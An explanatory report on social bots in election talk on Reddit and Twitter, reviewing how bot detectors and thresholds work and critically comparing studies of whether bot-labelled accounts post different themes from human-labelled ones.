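# Bots and people in election talk on Reddit and Twitter: how many accounts are automated, and do they want different things?

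## What counts as a bot, and how its part in election talk is measured

In social media research, a bot is an account that posts wholly or partly under the control of software. Bots have been used in election campaigns since at least 2010, when a small network of automated Twitter accounts smeared a candidate in a special election in Massachusetts. *Unpacking the Social Media Bot* (Gorwa and Guilbeault, 2018) counts this case among the first political uses of bots. Researchers have since reported bots in online discussion of American, French and German elections and of the Brexit referendum (Yang, Varol and colleagues, 2023, *Social Bots*). Most of this research covers Twitter, which became X in 2023, though a little covers Reddit, a site of discussion forums.

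Some researchers also compare what bots and people post about. Ng and Carley (2024), in *Assembling a multi-platform ensemble social bot detector*, looked at Reddit and Twitter just after the 2020 US presidential election and concluded that bots spread disinformation (false or misleading claims spread with intent to deceive) while people called for action.

A bot has no wishes, so the question of whether bots and people want different things is about what the accounts post and what their operators, the people or organisations that run them, are trying to achieve. If automated accounts push subjects that people would otherwise leave alone, a platform that removed them would change what an election conversation is about, whereas if they mostly repeat what people already say, removing them would reduce the number of posts but leave the subjects much the same. Either conclusion requires a count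 of the bots, which depends on what the researchers agreed to call a bot.

### Bots, trolls and coordinated networks

Researchers have not settled on a definition of a bot. Cresci (2020), in *A Decade of Social Bot Detection*, attributes this partly to differences between disciplines: computer scientists look at activity levels and the degree of automation, while social scientists look at political consequences. Ng and Carley (2025), in *What is a Social Media Bot?*, collected 18 definitions from academic papers published from 2016 to 2024. Some require that the account imitate a person, and several require malice. Requiring malice is a problem for this report because a researcher who counts only malicious accounts as bots has partly assumed that bots deceive. Ng and Carley instead define a bot by what it does automatically, such as creating or distributing content and forming or breaking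 relationships, whatever its purpose. One of the bots in their data, @CoronaUpdateBot, posted public health information.

In the context of elections, a troll is an account run by a person who hides who they are or who they work for. The standard example is the accounts of the Internet Research Agency, a company outside St Petersburg that allegedly paid hundreds of bloggers to post pro-Russian material under invented profiles. Journalists often called these accounts "Russian bots", although people ran them by hand.

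A partly automated account, which researchers also call a cyborg, mixes software and manual posting. During Britain's 2017 general election, some users let software use their own profiles for political purposes. Such an account is a bot under the definition above, even though it belongs to a real voter with sincere opinions. Researchers have not agreed on how much automation makes an account a cyborg. Gorwa and Guilbeault ask whether a person who schedules tweets is one, and what to call the account of a broadcaster like the BBC if it tweets automatically with occasional human oversight.

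A coordinated network is a group of accounts, automated or not, that act together under hidden common direction. *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025) summarises preliminary evidence pointing to such a network on TikTok during Romania's 2024 presidential election. The accounts generated fake engagement for one candidate, according to that evidence. He went from unknown to first place in the first round within weeks, and the constitutional court annulled that round. People can do this work as well as software can, so an investigator who looks only for automation may miss it.

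Automation, deception and falsehood are separate properties, and an account can have any one without the others. A bot that posts accurate flood warnings and identifies itself as a bot is automated, but it isn't deceptive or false. A paid troll who posts true but carefully chosen news stories deceives readers about who is posting, but says nothing false. A voter who shares a false rumour about stolen ballots by hand, believing it, spreads a falsehood without automation or any intent to deceive. A detector is a program that estimates from an account's data how likely the account is to be a bot, so it measures only automation.

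### How Twitter and Reddit differ

On Twitter, people follow accounts, and a post spreads when someone reposts it to their own followers. An operator can make a message more visible, which researchers call amplification, by having many accounts repost it. Reddit users generally go by pseudonyms and post in topic communities called subreddits. Readers vote posts up or down, and volunteer moderators remove content that breaks a community's rules. To reach many people on Reddit, an operator has to get past the moderators and win votes in each community.

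Sun, Gaskin and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Reddit Bot Ecosystem*, suggest that these checks may make covert bots a less severe problem on Reddit than on other large platforms. They did not measure this, and their data would miss many covert bots because they come from bots that users had publicly identified. Reddit also has many openly declared bots, which a simple count does not separate from other bots.

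Twitter and Reddit expose different amounts of information about each account. A Twitter profile gave researchers a username, a longer display name, a self-description, counts of followers and of accounts followed, and a mark for verified users. Reddit has no separate display name and does not reveal who follows a user. One table in Ng and Carley's 2024 paper lists self-descriptions as available for Reddit, but another says there are none. A detector has less information to use with a Reddit account, and researchers designed most detectors for Twitter. The bot percentages for the two platforms are therefore measurements of unequal quality.

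### The steps of a bot study

Most studies of bots in election talk begin by collecting posts from a set period that contain chosen keywords or hashtags, such as the candidates' names. *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* (2021), for example, draws on a dataset of more than 1.2 billion tweets about the 2020 US election and uses those from 20 June to 9 September. Collecting posts this way misses people who discuss the election without using the chosen terms.

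The researchers then run the accounts through a detector. The best known is Botometer, from Indiana University, which computed more than 1,000 features of a Twitter account from its profile, contacts, wording, emotional tone, network and timing. Its developers trained it on accounts that already carried a label of bot or human. In the early versions the classifier was a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote on the account, and the bot score was the fraction of trees that voted "bot". As Yang and colleagues explain, users commonly misread a score of 0.7 as a 70% chance that the account was automated. To get that probability one also has to know how common bots are to begin with, which is what Bayes' theorem expresses:

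P(bot | score) = P(bot) × P(score | bot) / P(score)

P(bot) is the share of bots among all accounts, whatever their scores. A later version of Botometer reported a probability of this kind and set P(bot) at 0.15, based on a 2017 estimate that 9 to 15% of active Twitter accounts were bots. The true share in an election conversation may be quite different, and it is usually what researchers want to find out.

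Some accounts never get a bot score. *Deterrence Effects of Social Media Interventions on Health Misinformation Dissemination* (2026) studied 96,836 accounts that had endorsed false claims about cancer, and a third had no score, mostly because Twitter had suspended them or they no longer existed. Suspended accounts probably include a higher share of bots than other accounts do, so a team that runs its detector long after the event may well undercount bots.

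Researchers then choose a threshold, the score above which they call an account a bot. There is no official value, and Ng and Carley report that earlier work used anything from 0.2 to 0.7. The same score can also mean different things in different versions of a detector. *Perils and Challenges of Social Media and Election Manipulation Analysis* (2019), on the 2018 US midterms, lowered the usual threshold of 0.5 to 0.3 because Botometer's developers had rescaled the scores. *A General Method to Find Highly Coordinating Communities in Social Media* (2021) uses two cut-offs, labelling accounts below 0.2 as human and those above 0.6 as bots, and leaves the accounts in between unlabelled.

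A lower threshold catches more bots but also mislabels more people. According to *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022), researchers who expect many bots will choose a low threshold, so their expectation shapes what they measure. Yang and colleagues, several of whom built Botometer, prefer comparing the whole distribution of scores between two groups to relying on a single threshold. Where a yes-or-no label is unavoidable, they suggest repeating the analysis at several thresholds.

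With the accounts labelled, the researchers count the bots and compare the two groups' posts.

### What detector errors do to the count

Two numbers describe how well a detector sorts accounts. Sensitivity is the fraction of real bots that it labels as bots. Specificity is the fraction of real people that it labels as human. A person whom it wrongly labels a bot is a false positive. Take 100 accounts, 10 of them bots, and an invented detector with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%:

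| | Labelled bot | Labelled human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real bots | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Real people | 9 (false positives) | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The detector labels 17% of the accounts as bots when only 10% are, and more than half of the accounts it labels as bots belong to people. This happens because people outnumber bots nine to one in this sample, so even a modest error rate among people produces nearly as many mistakes as there are bots. If 50 of the 100 accounts were bots, the same detector would label 45 accounts as bots, and only five of those would belong to people. The measured error rates of real detectors vary a good deal with the accounts being tested.

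These errors distort any comparison of what the two groups talk about. Suppose that 60% of real bots and 20% of real people post about voter fraud, a gap of 40 percentage points. If mislabelled accounts post about it at the same rate as others of their true type, the figures will be about 39% for accounts labelled "bot" and 21% for those labelled "human", less than half the real gap. Errors can also produce a gap where none exists. If the nine mislabelled people are partisans whom the detector mistook for bots because they post so often, the "bot" group will look more partisan for reasons unrelated to automation.

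"Bot-labelled accounts" and "human-labelled accounts" are therefore safer terms when describing a study's findings. Many papers simply write "bots" and "humans"; *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020* does so openly, for brevity.

### Accounts, posts and topics

The automated share of a conversation can mean the percentage of accounts that are bots or the percentage of posts that come from bots, and the two can differ widely. If the 10 bots in the example write 50 posts each and the 90 people write five each, bots make up 10% of the accounts and 53% of the posts. AutoModerator, Reddit's official moderation bot, is an extreme case. It is one account, and it has written more than 600 million comments since July 2015, according to Sun and colleagues. It is not always clear which share a paper reports. Ng and Carley open their 2025 paper by saying that 20% of "chatter" about global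 events comes from bots, but that figure is a percentage of users.

To compare what the groups post about, researchers often use a topic model, a statistical method that produces lists of words that tend to occur together across many posts, such as "ballot, mail, count, signature". The lists have no titles, so someone has to read each one, decide what it is about and merge those that seem to overlap. Ng and Carley did this by hand for their 2020 election posts. Sun and colleagues, who studied what Reddit bots write about, manually sorted their model's many fine-grained topics into 13 broad domains. The researchers can then calculate what proportion of each group's posts falls under each theme. Because the method is based on vocabulary, a post that alleges fraud with mail-in ballots and a post that rebuts the allegation may well end up under the same theme.

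### Data access before and after 2023

This research depends on data that the platforms control. From about 2010, many of them let outside programs fetch posts and profiles through an API (application programming interface). *Post-Post-API Age* (2025) calls this period a "golden age" for researchers. Twitter was unusually open and later added an access track for verified academics, while Facebook shared little about individual accounts. This is the main reason most research on bots is about Twitter. For Reddit, Ng and Carley, like many others, relied on Pushshift, an outside archive of the site's posts and comments.

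In 2023 both platforms ended free access to their data. Twitter did so first, charging $5,000 for the million tweets a month that academics had once received free, according to *Social Media Bot Detection Research* (2025). It also threatened to sue researchers who did not delete the datasets they already held. Reddit announced in April that it would charge for access, and began doing so on 1 July. Botometer, which needed live data from Twitter, stopped working at about the same time. Public checks fell from roughly 520 a day in June to zero by early July, according to *When Does the Public Become Suspicious of Bots?* (Elmas, 2026). The tool returned in September 2024, but gave only past scores.

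X changed its API pricing again in 2026, switching to pay-per-use charges and keeping free access only for public utility apps, according to *X shifts API to Pay-Per-Use; free plan effectively discontinued* (Roboin, 2026). The new charges replaced flat rates of $200 and $5,000, according to *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* (Duong, 2026). A small project may now cost less, but a study as large as earlier ones would still need a large budget.

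The European Union's Digital Services Act gives vetted researchers a legal way to request platforms' internal data. Goanta and colleagues see two obstacles. The research must concern systemic risks in the EU, which seems to rule out most studies of an American election, and applicants must specify the data they need without knowing what the platform holds.

Old Reddit data is still easier to get than old Twitter data. Sun and colleagues took the complete posting histories of 3,389 bots from a public archive, years after free access to the API ended. Studies of Twitter have relied heavily on datasets from before 2023, which predate the language models that, as Elmas notes, have cut the cost of a convincingly human bot to almost nothing.

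## The view that bots spread disinformation and people call for action

On this view, operators use automated accounts to spread false claims in election conversations, while people urge one another to act. The claim about bots is widely held. *Social Media Bot Detection Research*, a literature review, lists Russia, the United States, France, Brazil and Ukraine among the countries where Twitter bots have influenced elections, often by spreading misinformation. However, according to *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025), some studies found that bots contributed significantly to the spread of low-credibility content, while others found that they contributed only marginally.

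The claim that people call for action is based mainly on a 2024 study by Ng and Carley, who regard bots as a way to pressure people. In earlier work on the 2021 debate over coronavirus vaccines, they reported that users surrounded by active, coordinated bots changed their stance on the vaccine.

### How the detector labels an account

Ng and Carley built their own detector, BotBuster For Everyone, because Botometer and a similar Twitter tool, BotHunter, could not score an account with missing data. They trained it on several Twitter collections, 667 Reddit accounts and 1,862 Instagram accounts. For Reddit, they took the top 500 "bad bots" from a public ranking based on users' complaints, and used the people who had complained as the human examples. The Instagram accounts were fake followers that Ng and Carley had bought. The two largest Twitter collections together contained more than 76,000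 accounts, so Reddit supplied less than 1% of the training accounts.

The detector has a separate classifier for each part of an account:

| Part of the account | What the classifier looks at | Kind of model |
|---|---|---|
| Username | Numbers of capital and small letters, digits and punctuation marks; entropy | Decision tree |
| Display name (the paper's "screen name") | The same, plus emojis, hashtags and words | Decision tree |
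| Self-description | Words | Decision tree |
| Account data | Followers, accounts followed, posts, likes, verified or protected status | Gradient boosting (trees built in sequence, each correcting the last) |
| Posts | Words, and numbers of likes, reposts, replies and quotes | Random forest |

When a classifier uses words as input, it weights each one by TF-IDF, a statistic that is high when a word appears often in one text but in few others.

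Entropy is meant to pick out names that look randomly generated. Ng and Carley collected 3.8 million names, worked out how common each character was, and then calculated for a name X with n characters:

H(X) = −Σ P(xᵢ) log₂ P(xᵢ), summed from i = 1 to n

Here P(xᵢ) is the frequency of the name's i-th character. They found that this feature contributed substantially to separating bots from people, and they connect it with earlier findings that random-looking names indicate automation. But the printed formula doesn't quite measure randomness. A character with a frequency of 8% adds 0.29 to the score, while one with a frequency of 1% adds only 0.07. A name made of rare characters therefore scores lower than an equally long name made of common ones, and long names tend to score higher than short ones. The score can still be useful, because a decision tree can split accounts at low values as easily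 as at high ones.

For each part of the account, Ng and Carley tried four kinds of tree-based model. They kept the most accurate one that classified at least some Reddit and Instagram accounts correctly, where those platforms had the data. For self-descriptions, they chose a model with 70.48% accuracy over one with 81.59% because the more accurate model got every Instagram account wrong.

They then applied Platt scaling, which uses logistic regression to turn each classifier's raw output into a probability, so that the outputs of different classifiers are comparable. Each classifier gives one probability that the account is a bot and another that it is human. The detector averages each probability over the parts of the account that have data, then labels the account according to the larger average.

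Suppose a Reddit account has a username, account data and posts, and the three classifiers put the probability of a bot at 0.70, 0.40 and 0.55. The average is 0.55, against 0.45 for a human, so the detector labels the account a bot. If the account also had a display name and a self-description that scored 0.40 each, the average would fall to 0.49 and the detector would label it human. The method can label any account, but the label may depend on which fields the platform provides.

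Because the two probabilities add up to one, choosing the larger is the same as setting a threshold of 0.5, although Ng and Carley present this rule as a way of doing without a threshold. The rule's advantage is that everyone who uses the detector this way applies the same cut-off.

The posts classifier uses words to identify bots, and its largest training collection came from the 2018 US midterm elections, with bots making up 84% of the accounts. An account that writes about voting the way those bots did may be more likely to get a bot label, which could affect the study's comparison of what bots and people write about. Ng and Carley acknowledge that their Twitter training data lean towards financial and election bots, and worry that the detector will miss bots that post about other things.

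### What the accounts posted after the 2020 election

Joe Biden defeated Donald Trump in the election of 3 November 2020, and Trump and his supporters responded with unfounded claims of fraud. Mail-in voting was already a common target. The Election Integrity Partnership, a coalition of research groups that tracked false claims about the election, found in *Then and Now* that tweets mentioning mail-in voting fraud had increased dramatically since 2016.

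Ng and Carley collected posts about the alleged fraud and the protests over it from 3 to 9 November:

| | Twitter | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 4,351,111 | 4,403 |
| Users | 1,183,313 | 2,449 |
| Users labelled bots | 29.45% | 35.04% |
| Approximate number of bot-labelled users | 348,000 | 860 |

They infer from the percentages that bots concentrated their election discussion on Reddit, where subreddits and reply threads make discussion easier. This can only be true of proportions, since Twitter had about 400 times as many bot-labelled accounts as Reddit. The inference also relies on a detector that correctly labelled only about 35% of the Reddit accounts with known labels.

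To compare what the groups posted about, Ng and Carley separated the posts by platform and by label, which gave them four groups. They then ran a widely used topic model called Latent Dirichlet Allocation (LDA). LDA treats each post as a mixture of topics and each topic as a set of word probabilities, and looks for the topics that best account for the words in the posts. After merging some of the word lists by hand, they had six themes:

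- voter fraud in particular states, especially Michigan, Nevada and Georgia
- voter fraud in general
- fraud with mail-in ballots
- news about the election and the protests
- doubts about the integrity of the election
- calls to fight voter fraud, especially with the slogan "stop the steal"

Talk of mail-in ballot fraud was most prominent among accounts labelled as bots on Reddit, followed by those on Twitter. Calls to fight fraud were most prominent among accounts labelled as human, again on Reddit first and then Twitter. Ng and Carley conclude that bots spread disinformation by insinuating that mail-in ballots, and therefore the election, were rigged, while people called for action.

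The best evidence for this view is that bot-labelled accounts led on disinformation and human-labelled accounts led on calls for action on both Reddit and Twitter, even though the two sites have different users and different ways of spreading a post. A peculiarity of one site would not produce the same pattern on both, but a bias in the detector could, because Ng and Carley used the same detector for both.

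The difference is one of degree, since both themes appeared in all four groups. The themes overlap, because a post that says "stop the steal" also alleges a theft. Ng and Carley report no test of whether the ranking could be due to chance. That is unlikely to matter for Twitter, with its millions of posts, but it may well matter for Reddit. Users there wrote 1.8 posts each on average. At that rate, the 860 accounts labelled as bots would have written only about 1,500 posts across six themes, few enough that a handful of busy accounts could change the order.

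The way the data were collected may also have affected the themes. Ng and Carley's 2025 paper cites the 2024 study as one source for a larger set of tweets about the same election, gathered with search terms that included #voterfraud, #VoteByMail and #SaveTheUSPS (about the postal service). If the 2024 study used similar terms, voter fraud would be prominent in every group, whatever else its members cared about.

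Ng and Carley present the result cautiously, calling it a "short study" of a small proportion of online discourse, included to illustrate that the detector works on more than one platform. They treat a closer look at the bot-labelled accounts, and at how they differ from the human-labelled ones, as outside the paper's scope. They write "disinformation" in the results section, only "information" in the caption of the chart of themes, and "(dis)information" in the conclusion. The milder versions are easier to defend, because they did not check whether the posts were false or whether anyone meant to deceive.

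Their later work gives bots a wider range of roles. In *The dual personas of social media bots* (2025), Ng and Carley describe fifteen types of bot and say that operators use them to spread both good and bad information. In *Bots, Bias, and Influence* (2026), they describe bots ranging from simple scripts, including harmless announcement bots, to complex agents that manipulate people.

### A narrower agenda in Brazil

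A much larger dataset from Brazil supports a related claim, that bots push a narrow agenda while people discuss many topics. *Echoes of Automation* (Bal and Pacheco, 2025) analysed more than 315 million tweets from 30 August 2018 to 30 June 2022. The period begins shortly before the presidential election that the far-right candidate Jair Bolsonaro won and ends a few months before the next one. Pacheco had collected the tweets by tracking candidates' names, official accounts, campaign hashtags and the electoral authorities.

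Bal and Pacheco studied topics only for October 2018, the most intense month of the campaign. They trained one LDA topic model on tweets from bot-labelled accounts and another on tweets from human-labelled accounts, each with 20 topics. They used ChatGPT to help interpret the word lists, then named the topics by hand.

In the bot-labelled tweets, Bolsonaro's name appeared in several topics, often next to words such as "president", "elected" and "campaign". Other topics contained religious appeals, or references to the "gay kit", alleged teaching material at the centre of a moral panic. The human-labelled tweets mentioned more of the candidates, including Fernando Haddad of the Workers' Party, Ciro Gomes and Marina Silva. They were also about how and where to vote, economic and social problems, and what taking part in democracy meant to the writer.

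The paper prints only the first five topics for each group, and the contrast is hard to see in them. Bolsonaro's name is among the top words in two of the five bot topics and two of the five human topics, and one of the bot topics is about Haddad's campaign. The claim that bots focused on Bolsonaro therefore depends largely on the 30 topics that Bal and Pacheco left out for lack of space.

Even if the result is right, it matches only part of what Ng and Carley concluded. Bal and Pacheco did not separate true claims from false ones, so they cannot show that the bots spread disinformation. The printed human topic closest to a call to action is about voting and turnout, and its top words include "vote" and "let's".

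Their other analyses cover the whole period and use three thresholds. They labelled an account as a bot if its score from BotometerLite, a lighter version of Botometer, was at least 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. Accounts below the chosen threshold counted as human, so at 0.9 the human group includes many accounts that would count as bots at the lower thresholds.

For each day, Bal and Pacheco calculated what proportion of each group's tweets were original tweets, retweets, replies or quotes. They also measured how positive or negative the wording was, using a Portuguese dictionary of emotional terms. They converted each tweet's raw score x to a value between −1 and 1:

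S = x / √(x² + 15)

A raw score of 1 becomes 0.25 and a raw score of 7 becomes 0.875, which keeps a few very emotional tweets from dominating the daily average. They smoothed both sets of results over 14 days. The choice of threshold made a considerable difference:

| Threshold | What bot-labelled accounts posted | Their emotional tone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Mainly retweets and replies; 5–10% original tweets | Mildly negative and fairly flat; nearer neutral than the human group's |
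| 0.7 | Mainly retweets and replies; 5–10% original tweets | Stable, while the human group's swung more sharply around political events |
| 0.9 | Replies rose from about 25% to nearly 80% after the election; original tweets rarely above 20% | Average near neutral, but with more extreme spikes than the human group's |

Bots produced little original material at all three thresholds. Bal and Pacheco also write in their abstract that bots kept to a narrower emotional range than people, but this holds only at thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.9, bots had the wider range. They suggest that the highest-scoring bots may be more specialised or aggressive. The reversal could also arise because a stricter threshold leaves fewer accounts in the bot group, and an average over fewer tweets varies more from day to day.

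The rise in replies is the study's most striking result. The human group's reply rate stayed between 20% and 40% throughout. Bal and Pacheco interpret the rise as a tactic for entering conversations to amplify messages, disrupt discussion or insert propaganda. They may be right, but the topic analysis does not show what the replies were about, since it stops three days after the 28 October vote and uses the 0.5 threshold.

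### Posting habits across seven events

Ng and Carley's 2025 paper covers many more accounts, but it is about how bots and people behave rather than what they want. It combines Twitter data on seven events from 2018 to 2021: elections in Asia, Canada and the United States, the coronavirus pandemic, protests against American lockdowns, and the release of two superhero films. Nearly all of the roughly 200 million users come from the pandemic dataset. The three election datasets contain about 4.5 million, or roughly 2%.

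Ng and Carley labelled the accounts with BotHunter at a threshold of 0.7. They then used software to count certain kinds of words and actions, averaged the counts for each user and compared the two groups. Some of the averages were:

| | Bot-labelled | Human-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Total tweets | 56,779 | 10,695 |
| Hashtags | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| Mentions of other users | 1.18 | 1.10 |
| Replies | 0.67 | 3.31 |
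| Quotes | 0.51 | 2.05 |
| Abusive terms | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| First-person pronouns | 0.71 | 0.73 |

With so many users, almost any difference is statistically significant, including the tiny one in first-person pronouns. The differences in total tweets, replies and quotes are large enough to matter. Ng and Carley conclude that bots do what is easy to automate, such as posting often and adding hashtags, while people do more of the things that require following a conversation.

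Retweets complicate comparing bots' language with people's, because a bot that retweets a person is using that person's words. Ng and Carley repeated the analysis for the two film datasets with retweets removed, and most of the differences remained. They did not report the same check for the elections. They also compared the word counts with those from about 7 million Telegram messages on the pandemic and found a similar pattern, which suggests that the differences are not confined to Twitter, but they had no Reddit data.

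Bot-labelled accounts also posted more in line with their profiles. Among accounts that described themselves by a family role, the bot-labelled ones used family words at an average rate of 0.19, compared with 0.04 for the human-labelled ones. Among accounts that called themselves "conservative" or "american", the bot-labelled ones wrote mostly about politics, while the human-labelled ones covered a wider range of topics. Ng and Carley take this as a sign that operators design bots to fit in with a particular audience.

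Among the most frequent communicators in the Asian election data, the bots' connections formed stars, in which many outer accounts connect to a central one, while the people's connections formed branching trees. A star suits an operator who wants to send one message unaltered to many accounts. This pattern fits the idea of bots as distributors, although it comes from only 20 accounts.

Averages across all the events are dominated by the pandemic and may be a poor guide to election talk. On average, people used more emotional language than bots, but in the American and Canadian election data bots used more. Human-labelled accounts were generally more likely to state an identity in their profiles, but in the American election data 20.6% of bot-labelled accounts did so, compared with 12.7% of human-labelled ones.

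The result for replies also conflicts with the one from Brazil. Ng and Carley found that people replied much more than bots, while Bal and Pacheco found that the highest-scoring bots turned mainly to replies after the election. The conflict could come from the studies' different detectors or thresholds, or from a real difference between the bots in Brazil and those elsewhere.

These measures show that accounts labelled as bots tend to behave differently from accounts labelled as human, which makes it more plausible that the two groups play different roles. But none of the measures counts false claims or calls to action, so they do not show that bots spread disinformation or that people call for action.

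### Why the roles might divide

The argument that bots and people play different roles starts with how easily bots can repeat a false story. Once an operator has written one about ballots, posting it ten thousand times takes hardly more effort than posting it once. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* describes bots as ideal for this work because software can reshare many posts quickly. Readers may also believe the story without much trust in the account that posts it, if they see it often enough or already want to believe it.

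Readers have to do more to answer a call to action. Someone who goes to a protest gives up time and may take a risk, which makes sense only if others will turn up too. It helps to know the person asking, or at least to believe they have something at stake. Li, Vasarhelyi and Vedres (2026) argue in *Social bots weaken activist cohesion* that movements depend on such ties, through which participants recognise one another as allies and coordinate.

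Li and colleagues followed Twitter users at the core of the 2020 Black Lives Matter protests from the peak in June to September, and measured how closely the people around each user stayed connected to one another. The more those people had interacted with bots during the peak, the more their connections tended to weaken afterwards, and the loss was concentrated among the movement's supporters. This association does not prove that the bots caused the loss, but it is consistent with the idea that bots add messages to a movement without adding the relationships that hold it together.

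In the same data, however, bots also took part in a conversation about mobilising. Bot-labelled accounts made up 55% of the core network in June. By September, 12% of them were still involved in retweets about Black Lives Matter, compared with 5% of the human-labelled accounts.

There is some experimental evidence that people respond less to bots. In *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026) set up two Reddit accounts, one that looked like a person's and one that identified itself as a bot. Each gave small awards to randomly chosen users, with a message praising their logic, empathy or moral integrity, or saying they had won a lottery. The experiment covered 2,442 posts and comments, including a control group that received nothing.

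Recipients were significantly more likely to write back to the human account than to the bot. Neither account's awards made people post more over the next 12 hours, and people who received lottery awards from the bot posted less than the control group. That last result could be due to chance, because Oda and colleagues did not correct for the many comparisons they made. They also excluded political subreddits, and an award is a much weaker prompt than an appeal to join a protest.

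A bot on Weibo, a Chinese microblogging platform, had a similarly limited effect. It used a language model to comment on people's posts. Other users then engaged more with those posts, but the bot did not get people to post more overall, according to *Research Finds AI-Powered Bots Increase Social Media Post Engagement* (2025), a news release from INFORMS, the professional association that published the study.

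The argument from trust applies best to bots that people recognise as bots. An operator who wants to mobilise voters can disguise the account, and if the disguise works, readers will trust it as much as they would a stranger. The argument also concerns whether a call to action succeeds, while Ng and Carley's 2024 study measured how often accounts posted one. Software can repeat "stop the steal" as easily as a false story about mail-in ballots. Explaining why bots would post fewer calls therefore requires a further assumption, either that operators know such calls tend to fail when they come from bots or that operators have no interest in getting people to act.

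Ng and Carley themselves think that bots also mobilise people. Their 2024 paper gives protests as an example of the offline harm that bot campaigns can cause. Their 2025 paper includes a category of "activist bot" and lists its harmful use as to "trigger and initiate activism".

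## The view that bots mostly amplify what people already say

The rival view is that bots add volume and speed to an election conversation but few new subjects. People write the false stories and the calls to protest, and bots repeat both. If so, bots and people differ in behavior rather than goals, and any gap between their themes depends on which people the bots repeat. Bal and Pacheco found that Brazilian bots rarely wrote original posts, which fits this view but doesn't show whose words the bots were repeating. Studies of who retweets whom come closer to showing this.

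### Retweets and replies in 2016

Alessandro Bessi and Emilio Ferrara published an early study of this kind just before the 2016 US presidential election. They used 23 search terms to collect 20.7 million tweets from nearly 2.8 million users, posted between 16 September and 21 October. Twitter's limits on data requests kept them from scoring everyone, so they ran the first version of Botometer on the 50,000 most active accounts, with a threshold of 0.5. These accounts made up about 2% of the users but had posted about 60% of the tweets. Ferrara later wrote in *Bots, elections, and social media* (2019) that Botometer labelled 7,183 of them as bots and about 40,000 as human, and left the rest undecided.

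People retweeted bots about as much as they retweeted other people, with no statistically significant difference. But they replied far more to other people than to bots, and bots got most of their replies from other bots. Ferrara suggests that unsophisticated bots could not write anything engaging enough to start a conversation.

These results show that bots' posts reached people, but not where the posts came from. Of the 13 bot tweets that Bessi and Ferrara printed as examples, ten are retweets, and one of those repeats a person's call to action, Donald Trump's appeal to his supporters to vote. Thirteen chosen examples can't establish a pattern, but they show that one account can fit both halves of Ng and Carley's contrast.

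The tone of the tweets fits this view less well. Bots that tweeted about Trump posted almost nothing negative, and their tweets were the most positive set in the data. If they had repeated people at random, their tone would have matched that of people in general. An operator can produce this skew without writing any tweets, by retweeting only Trump's admirers, but that selection adds a slant that the conversation didn't have before.

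The differences between bots and people had faded by 2018. Ferrara describes a follow-up study of about 245,000 accounts that discussed both the 2016 and the 2018 elections. In 2016, the bots left shorter gaps between tweets than people did, especially in the range from ten minutes to three hours. In 2018, the gaps were statistically indistinguishable, and the bots' tone was much closer to people's. Ferrara thinks bots had adapted to escape detection. That may be right, but the 2018 data contained fewer than three tweets per account, compared with about 34 in 2016, so any difference in timing would have been harder to detect.

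### A year of the 2018 midterms

In *Down the bot hole*, Luceri, Cardoso and Giordano (2020) followed the conversation about the 2018 US midterm elections from December 2017 to December 2018. They started from a public list of 171 million tweets, about a quarter of which had disappeared before they could retrieve them. They kept the 98 million from accounts they had labelled with Botometer in earlier work.

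| | Bot-labelled | Human-labelled |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | 184,545 | 758,581 |
| Tweets per account | 218 | 70 |
| Original tweets | 14% | 18% |
| Retweets | 81% | 74% |
| Replies | 5% | 8% |

Bots and people both tended to retweet. They differed more in how much they posted, with the average bot posting three times as much as the average person.

The number of tweets from bots rose and fell with the number from people. The weekly counts had a correlation above 0.97 (1 is a perfect match) for original tweets, retweets and replies. Luceri and colleagues interpret this as a deliberate attempt to mimic people. A simpler explanation is that both groups responded to the same news and the approaching vote, and that bots that retweet people post most when people do. Weekly totals cannot show which group moved first within a week.

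More than a third of people's retweets were of content from bots. Luceri and colleagues call this alarming, but it is roughly what one would expect if people paid no attention to who had written a tweet, because bots wrote 5.7 million of the 15.3 million original tweets in the data, or 37%. The 2016 result on retweets suggests the same.

The same 37% figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that bots only repeat people. A tweet counted as "original" if it was neither a retweet nor a reply, so a copied slogan or a link to a news story would qualify. Even so, the bots supplied a good deal of the material that others went on to share. Original tweets made up 25% of the output of bots that joined the conversation around election day, compared with 13% for bots that had been there since the previous winter, although the late arrivals posted only about 159,000 tweets in all.

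Bots also tweeted proportionally more than people did about QAnon, the conspiracy theory that Trump was secretly fighting a ring of child traffickers. Luceri and colleagues classed an account as hyperactive if it was active for more than a day and averaged more than one tweet a day. Hyperactive bots posted 38% of all the tweets but 62% of the 1.6 million about QAnon. By these figures, QAnon took up about 2.7% of the hyperactive bots' tweets and 1.3% of the hyperactive people's. Both percentages may be too high, because the hashtags used to find QAnon tweets included some general ones, such as #wakeupamerica. Even so, the twofold difference between hyperactive bots and hyperactive people suggests that bots amplified some subjects more than others.

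Luceri and colleagues attribute the preference for retweets to the difficulty of writing original tweets and replies, which requires software that can handle language. That explanation soon became dated, as Ferrara warned in 2019 that GPT-2, an early language model, made it easy to generate short posts that looked genuine. Bots can now write as much as their operators like, so results from 2016 and 2018 may be a poor guide to how much original material today's bots post. Bots that write can still mainly amplify other people, though, as the Weibo bot did by writing comments that mostly drew attention to other people's posts.

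### The most and least bot-like accounts in 2020

For *Social Bots and Social Media Manipulation in 2020*, a study of that year's presidential election, a team at the University of Southern California obtained Botometer scores for about a third of the users in its data. To avoid borderline cases, it labelled the tenth with the highest scores as bots and the tenth with the lowest as human, and set aside everyone in between.

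This should reduce the number of mislabelled accounts, but the discarded 80% probably includes many partly automated accounts, and comparing two extremes makes bots and people look more different than they would in the whole population. Some doubtful cases also remained, since the lowest score in the bot group was 0.485, below the threshold of 0.5 that Bessi and Ferrara used.

The team then used campaign hashtags to sort the accounts into left-leaning and right-leaning. Bots mostly retweeted people on their own side, and more than 80% of retweets stayed within a political camp. People also mostly retweeted others on their own side. The bots' retweets are the most direct evidence that bots took their material from people, because they show which accounts the bots were repeating. Left-leaning bots became active around particular events, while right-leaning bots kept up a high volume throughout.

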